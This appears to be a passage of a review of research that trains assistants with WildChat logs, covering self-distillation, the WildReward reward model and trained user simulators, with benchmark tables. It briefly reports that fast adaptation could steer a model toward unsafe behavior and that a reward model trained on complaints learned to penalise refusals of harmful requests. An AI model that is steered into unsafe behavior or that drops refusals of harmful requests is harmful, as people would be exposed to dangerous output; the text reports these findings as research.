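| MMLU-Pro | 58.1 | 51.2 |

The creative-writing score is uncertain. It appears as 12.6 in a plain-text copy of the table, which would be a rise, but the paper reports substantially worse performance on every benchmark. The other four scores each follow a downward arrow, so the correct figure is probably 2.6, with the arrow misread as a 1.

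Imitation halved Qwen3-4B's win rate on AlpacaEval, while self-distillation on the same conversations raised it. The self-distilled version scored 27 points higher than the one trained by imitation.

In 2023, imitating ChatGPT's answers turned base models such as LLaMA into far better assistants, though the Berkeley experiment found little gain in knowledge. Qwen3-4B was already an assistant, and it beat GPT-3.5-Turbo on many of these tests. SFT pulled it toward the older chatbot's answers, including ones users had complained about. MMLU-Pro, where it lost 6.9 points, was run here with step-by-step reasoning, so the model may have picked up a habit of reasoning less in its answers rather than forgotten facts.

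WildFeedback's answers are especially bad ones to imitate, because users expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. Imitating a random sample of WildChat might harm a model less. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also got worse when it imitated a much stronger model from its own family, so the age of the answers isn't the only problem.

When a developer has an old log and a new model, the old answers are therefore more useful as context for the user's reactions than as examples for the model to copy.

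### Adapting to one person's taste

Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested whether a model could adapt to one simulated user during use. In the first experiment, Qwen3-4B summarized Reddit posts for a simulated user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly answers. Qwen3-8B wrote the user's reactions and also judged the results. After 50 exchanges, the trained model beat its original version more than 85% of the time, and after 200 exchanges more than 95%. This matched or exceeded what the original model achieved when its prompt described the user's taste.

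When the simulated user's preference reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. In another experiment, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences in turn, with 500 exchanges for each, and largely kept the earlier ones. One of the three was for less filler praise at the start of answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the users and the judge in this experiment because smaller models had proved too unreliable.

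These experiments measure style, because the researchers instructed the judge to consider only matters such as tone, length and complexity, and not to check whether an answer was correct. The simulated users also commented clearly on nearly every answer, which real users don't. The researchers warn that someone could use the same fast adaptation to steer a model toward unsafe behavior, because the method doesn't distinguish helpful corrections from manipulative ones.

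### An independent rerun

Li, Pan and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Tencent compared this method with one of their own in *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (August 2026). They trained Qwen3-8B and Mistral's Ministral3-14B-Instruct on 15,000 examples from WildFB, another dataset derived from WildChat. The scores are averages over five runs. The last test measures the share of held-out WildChat requests on which a reward model scored the new answer above the logged one.

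| Test | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Ministral before | Ministral after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.6 | 79.8 | 65.9 | 63.5 |
| AlpacaEval (length-controlled) | 44.5 | 41.8 | 63.8 | 60.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.3 | 60.5 | 52.3 | 50.5 |
| Preferred to the logged answer | 77.4 | 75.7 | 80.0 | 78.2 |

All eight scores fell. The standard deviation between runs was at most 0.9 points on IFEval and 0.3 on the other tests, too small to explain the losses. On AlpacaEval, Qwen3-8B lost about as much as it had gained in the original experiment.

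Li and colleagues didn't replicate the original experiment exactly. They used different conversations and trained a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter), which the original team apparently didn't do. They also had a reason to want their own method to win, and they took the learning rate from the original paper without retuning it for the adapter. But a rate that was too low should have left the scores nearly unchanged rather than lowered them. Noisy data isn't an obvious explanation either, because the original method did little harm on randomly chosen WildChat conversations. The disagreement remains unexplained, and it makes the original gains look fragile.

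The rerun also included ordinary SFT on answers that each model had rewritten itself using the follow-ups. Qwen3-8B lost only 1.1 points on AlpacaEval and 0.6 on MMLU-Pro, whereas Qwen3-4B had lost 19.0 and 6.9 points when trained to imitate GPT's logged answers. The two experiments used different models and settings, but the contrast suggests that most of the earlier loss came from the logged answers rather than from fine-tuning itself.

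Li and colleagues think that the trouble comes from treating everything a user writes as one piece of feedback. Their method first splits each message into separate points and sorts them into three groups:

- requirements that any correct answer to the original request must meet, such as a factual correction
- optional refinements, such as an analogy that this user would like
- points that offer no reliable guidance, such as an unrelated new request

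For Qwen3-8B, 19% of the points in WildFB were requirements, 43% were optional, and 38% gave no guidance. The model learns the requirements by self-distillation, with an extra loss term that keeps it close to its original behavior. A second adapter learns when an optional refinement is worth adding.

Training on the requirements alone raised Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score from 44.5 to 47.0 and its IFEval score from 82.6 to 84.4. When the same adapter also learned the optional refinements, the scores dropped back to 44.6 and 82.9. This supports the diagnosis, but adding the refinements slightly raised both of Ministral's scores, so the problem may not affect every model. The complete method reached 47.7 on AlpacaEval and 86.4 on IFEval with Qwen3-8B. MMLU-Pro scores didn't improve for either model, so even the more selective method improved instruction following and the appeal of the answers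 but not knowledge.

Other critiques of self-distillation deal with mathematics and similar tasks, where the extra information is usually a correct solution rather than a user's reply. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) reports that models trained this way began to refer to a "reference solution" that wasn't in their prompt, and that their accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 training steps, then fell. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) found that performance dropped significantly when training moved on to different data.

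A user's reply may be safer to learn from because it seldom contains a complete answer. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the technique, concludes that full solutions are the least useful kind of extra information and that comments on specific errors can help. Only some replies in WildChat contain such comments. Li and colleagues used a Qwen model to assess the first follow-up to each request in WildFB, and it classified only about half as relevant, specific and clear enough to act on.

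## Reward models and simulated users built from WildChat

Self-distillation uses the logged answers in training, though it doesn't copy them. Researchers have also used WildChat to build training tools, including a reward model that predicts how users would react to an answer and a simulated user for the assistant to talk to. With both tools, the assistant trains on answers it writes itself rather than on the logged ones.

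### Grading answers by the user's reaction

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built the WildFB dataset to train the reward model they describe in *WildReward*. Li and colleagues used the same dataset in their rerun of self-distillation.

WildChat has only one answer to each request rather than a pair to compare, so Peng and colleagues graded every answer separately. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, read the follow-ups in the English and Chinese parts of WildChat-4.8M and sort them into five kinds:

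- rejection, such as telling the chatbot that it hasn't answered the question (grade 1)
- correction, such as pointing out that the code should have been in Python (grade 2)
- neutral or unclear, such as moving on to another question (no grade)
- positive engagement, such as calling the answer helpful and asking how to extend it (grade 3)
- clear satisfaction, such as thanking the chatbot for solving the problem (grade 4)

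Neutral messages made up about 82% of a sample of 10,000, and praise was as rare as in Meta's count. To get more positive examples, the researchers graded neutral messages as positive if they closely resembled a nearby positive one in meaning. They discarded the other neutral messages, leaving about 186,000 graded answers.

Some of these grades may reflect the labeling model's judgment more than the user's. When a follow-up is unclear, the instructions allow gpt-oss-120b to grade the answer as positive if it is very good and treat it as rejected if it is wrong or unsafe. Peng and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

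They trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to estimate the probability that an answer deserves more than each of the first three grades. Adding these probabilities gives the score:

$$R = 1+P(y>1)+P(y>2)+P(y>3)$$

If an answer has a 90% chance of deserving more than grade 1, a 60% chance of more than grade 2 and a 10% chance of more than grade 3, it scores 2.6.

### Complaints about correct refusals

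People often complain when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request. A reward model trained on these complaints without correction will learn that refusing is bad. Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to recheck the complaints for cases where the chatbot had refused a request that really was harmful. This corrected about 572 grades, or 0.3% of the dataset.

Retraining the 4B model without the corrections reduced how often it preferred a refusal to a harmful answer from 90.4% of test cases to 28.5%. On harmless requests, where refusing is the mistake, its accuracy rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. The uncorrected model was close to one that always prefers an answer to a refusal, which would score 0% on the harmful requests and 100% on the harmless ones.

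The large effect of so few grades is surprising. Leaving out the extra positive examples, which have no obvious connection to safety, also lowered the score on harmful requests, to 68.3%. The model's judgment of refusals therefore seems quite unstable, and a developer would need to test it separately before using the model.

### WildReward against models trained on annotated preferences

The table compares the 8B version of WildReward with four reward models trained on preference pairs. RM-Bench checks whether a reward model prefers the better answer even when the worse one has a more elaborate style, as in its hard version. In its easy version, the better answer has the more elaborate style. PPE has one part based on human preferences and another based on correctness.

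| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | PPE, human | PPE, correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildReward 8B | 86.0 | 83.5 | 69.7 | 62.5 | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 90.4 | 80.4 | 55.8 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 59.7 |
| Athene 8B | 84.8 | 89.8 | 51.4 | 64.6 | 62.0 | 70.1 |
| Skywork 8B | 93.1 | 70.5 | 49.3 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.9 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 95.1 | 92.1 | 54.0 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 70.2 |

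WildReward scores clearly below most of the other reward models on RewardBench but well above them on the hard version of RM-Bench. Its accuracy drops by only 13.8 points from the easy version to the hard one, while INF-ORM's and Athene's drop by about 38. Peng and colleagues suggest that users complain about long answers that are wrong, so a model trained on their reactions learns to give less weight to style.

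That is plausible, but WildReward also has a newer base model than the three 8B models it was compared with, and the grades may partly reflect gpt-oss-120b's own judgment. Comparing its RM-Bench score with that of another Qwen3-8B, trained on grades that gpt-oss-120b produced without the follow-ups, would have shown whether the users' reactions improved the score.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the users matter. Reward models trained on the same amount of data did better when the reactions came from ten times as many users. A wider range of topics could also explain this, as it could in Meta's comparison of many users with ten.

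### An assistant trained with WildReward

Peng and colleagues then used the reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with online DPO. Their method was much like the one Jin and colleagues had used with Athene, but with eight answers to each request instead of 64. The 20,000 requests came from a different dataset, Infinity-Instruct, so WildChat influenced the assistant only through the reward model. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy with ArmoRM.

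| Test | Before | Trained with ArmoRM | Trained with WildReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.6 | 86.7 | 87.9 |
| MATH-500 | 49.6 | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.0 | 50.3 | 48.9 |
| IFEval | 78.7 | 80.6 | 82.1 |
| AlpacaEval (length-controlled) | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 55.7 | 57.7 | 63.5 |

The assistant trained with WildReward improved on all four answer-scored tests, by an average of 2.7 points. But the copy trained with ArmoRM gained 1.8 points without any user reactions, so at most about a third of WildReward's gain on these tests can be credited to the logs. Even that lead is uncertain, since WildReward is ahead by 11 problems out of 500 on MATH-500 and behind on MMLU-Pro. Its advantage is much larger on the two judge-scored tests, where it gained an average of 8.0 points and ArmoRM gained 3.4.

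ArmoRM is also a fairly weak baseline, since it scored lowest of the eight comparison models on JudgeBench and on the correctness part of PPE. Training a copy with Athene or Skywork would have been a harder test.

Mathematics scores rose here, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues found that they fell sharply when Llama trained on WildChat requests alone. A fifth of the requests in this experiment were mathematics problems, which may have prevented a similar loss. WildReward raised the assistant's average over the six tests by 4.5 points in online training, but by only 0.5 points when the assistant wrote all its answers in advance.

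### Training a model to write the user's messages

A reward model can score an answer, but it can't generate the user's next message. Developers can prompt an ordinary assistant to play the user, but it has been trained to be helpful, clear and complete, while real users make typos, leave things out and change their minds.

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained UserLM to write the user's side of a conversation. They took 343,951 English conversations from WildChat and had GPT-4o summarize in general terms what each user wanted. UserLM learned to reproduce the user's next message from this summary and the conversation so far. The chatbot's answers served only as context, the reverse of how LMSYS trained Vicuna. UserLM also learned to output a special marker after the last answer to end the conversation.

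UserLM predicts users' words much better than an assistant model does. On WildChat conversations from people who weren't in the training data, the 8B version had a perplexity of 4.3, compared with 21.4 for Llama 3 8B Instruct. A perplexity of 4.3 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.3 equally likely tokens.

Naous and colleagues also compared how UserLM and GPT-4o behave as users. All figures are percentages except the F1 score, which is also out of 100.

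| Measure | GPT-4o playing a user | UserLM 8B | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording in opening messages | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Probability of human authorship, according to an AI detector | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Ends the conversation when the real user did (F1) | 1.4 | 63.5 | |
| Doesn't answer its own question | 38.9 | 94.0 | |
| Keeps to its goal when offered something else | 71.0 | 94.7 | |

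One test is whether a simulated user will answer its own question. It asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks for the answer. When GPT-4o played the user, it reverted to acting as an assistant and gave an answer more than 60% of the time.

Conversations with UserLM were also harder for the assistant. When GPT-4o helped with mathematics and programming tasks, it scored 74.6% with another copy of GPT-4o as the user and 57.4% with UserLM. Naous and colleagues interpret the lower score as a more realistic estimate of its performance. But UserLM gave somewhat less of the information in each task and often added requirements of its own, so the simulator may have caused some of the failures.

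Prompted simulators can still be useful for testing assistants, particularly if they are given more information about the person they are imitating. *SimulatorArena* (2025) compares them with 909 real conversations about mathematics tutoring and writing documents. With a profile of the user in the prompt, the simulators' correlation with people's ratings was over 0.7, 26% higher than with plain prompting.

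### Practicing with simulated users

UserLM's developers didn't train an assistant with it. Suh, Raj and colleagues at Berkeley built a similar simulator and did so in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small assistant, against four simulators, all based on the same 14B model:

- a role-player that wrote every user message
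- a role-player that continued from a real user's opening request
- a role-player that also took on a persona, such as an impatient user
- a model fine-tuned on WildChat users' messages, which also continued from a real opening request

Each conversation between the simulator and the assistant lasted up to five turns. Two judge models, which were given the simulated user's goal, then scored the conversation from 0 to 10. The assistant had five conversations from each starting point, and training reinforced its answers in those that scored above the average of the five. Each training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations.

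The researchers tested the trained assistants on 1,024 WildBench tasks. Each task has a checklist of about 11 requirements, and three other models voted on whether an answer met each requirement. The last row of the table shows a control without a simulator, in which the assistant wrote the next answer in real WildChat conversations and the same judges scored it.

| Training conversations | Requirements met | Win rate against the starting assistant |
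|---|---|---|
| None (starting assistant) | 51.1% | |
| Role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-player, real opening request | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-player, real opening request and persona | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Simulator fine-tuned on WildChat | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Real conversations, no simulator | 61.0% | 67.9% |

The fine-tuned simulator produced a gain of 10.4 points. The plain role-player produced 2.5 of those points, starting from real requests added 3.0, and learning follow-ups from real users added another 4.9. About three quarters of the gain therefore depended on real users' messages. Even the plain role-player's goals came from summaries of WildChat conversations, so the experiment doesn't show how much realistic topics contributed.

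The control assistant did as well on WildBench as the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator, which suggests that the benefit on this test came from real conversations rather than from simulating new ones. WildBench favors the control, because the control was also trained to give one answer to a fixed conversation. When the assistants talked with simulators instead, the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher out of 100 than the control. But the models that judged those conversations had also provided the training rewards.

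Increasing the fine-tuned simulator from 14 billion to 32 billion parameters also produced a better assistant, which met 64.8% of the requirements. Basing the role-player on a newer 32-billion-parameter model raised its result only from 57.7% to 59.2%, which was not a significant improvement.

### What people preferred

Suh and colleagues also recruited 283 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with two unnamed assistants for at least five turns. After every turn, they chose the better answer, and the conversation continued from that answer.

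Participants preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the starting assistant 58.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 54.3–61.8%). They preferred it to the one trained with the plain role-player 57.3% of the time. The assistant trained with the role-player won only 50.6% of its comparisons with the starting assistant, so people didn't notice an improvement. Both trained assistants had the same judges, so learning what the judges liked can't by itself explain why people preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator.

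The study compared the fine-tuned simulator only with the weakest role-player, which had no real opening requests. The participants' choices therefore can't show how much of the advantage came from the follow-ups. No one tried the assistant trained without a simulator, either.

Suh and colleagues report no tests scored against known answers, but they break down the WildBench results by task type. The fine-tuned simulator led the plain role-player by 12.9 points in creative writing and 11.8 in role-play, with no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Scores on checklist items about numerical accuracy, correct code, or obeying length and format limits also did not differ significantly from the starting assistant's.

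Some of the improvement may be stylistic. One participant praised the assistant's sections and bold headings, while others found its answers too long or too literary. The researchers didn't correct the results for length or formatting. But participants also described the assistant as more aware of the conversation, and its win rate tended to rise in later turns. Keeping track of what a user has said is a capability, although this study measured it only through people's preferences.

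### A smaller advantage in a later experiment

In October 2026, researchers at Google and Georgia Tech, including UserLM's first author, ran a similar comparison in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which the Berkeley researchers had also used when they repeated their own experiment. Both teams started the simulated conversations from real opening requests and measured the share of WildBench requirements met.

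| Simulator | Berkeley | Google and Georgia Tech |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting assistant) | 33.5% | 28.8% |
| Prompted to play a user | 37.8% | 39.8% |
| Fine-tuned on WildChat | 42.9% | 40.6% |

The starting scores differ partly because the teams used different judges. Fine-tuning the simulator on real users' messages added 5.1 points in the Berkeley experiment but only 0.8 in the later one. That 0.8-point difference is too small to be good evidence of a benefit, since the prompted simulator's result varied by about 0.7 points when the researchers sampled new answers from the same trained assistant.

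Simulator size may explain some of the disagreement, because the later team's simulators had only 4 billion parameters. The later team also rewarded each answer separately, whereas Berkeley's judges scored whole conversations. Rewarding each answer may have helped the assistant learn even from an unrealistic user.

The later team also trained a simulator that rates each answer from 1 to 5 before writing its next message. Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred the ratings in the simulator's training data from real users' reactions, so they are a model's estimates of what users thought. Using the simulator's ratings as the reward, instead of a separate judge's, raised the assistant's score to 41.4% and cut the computation by more than half. A prompted simulator that gave its own ratings reached 40.5%, so training on real users again added less than a percentage point.
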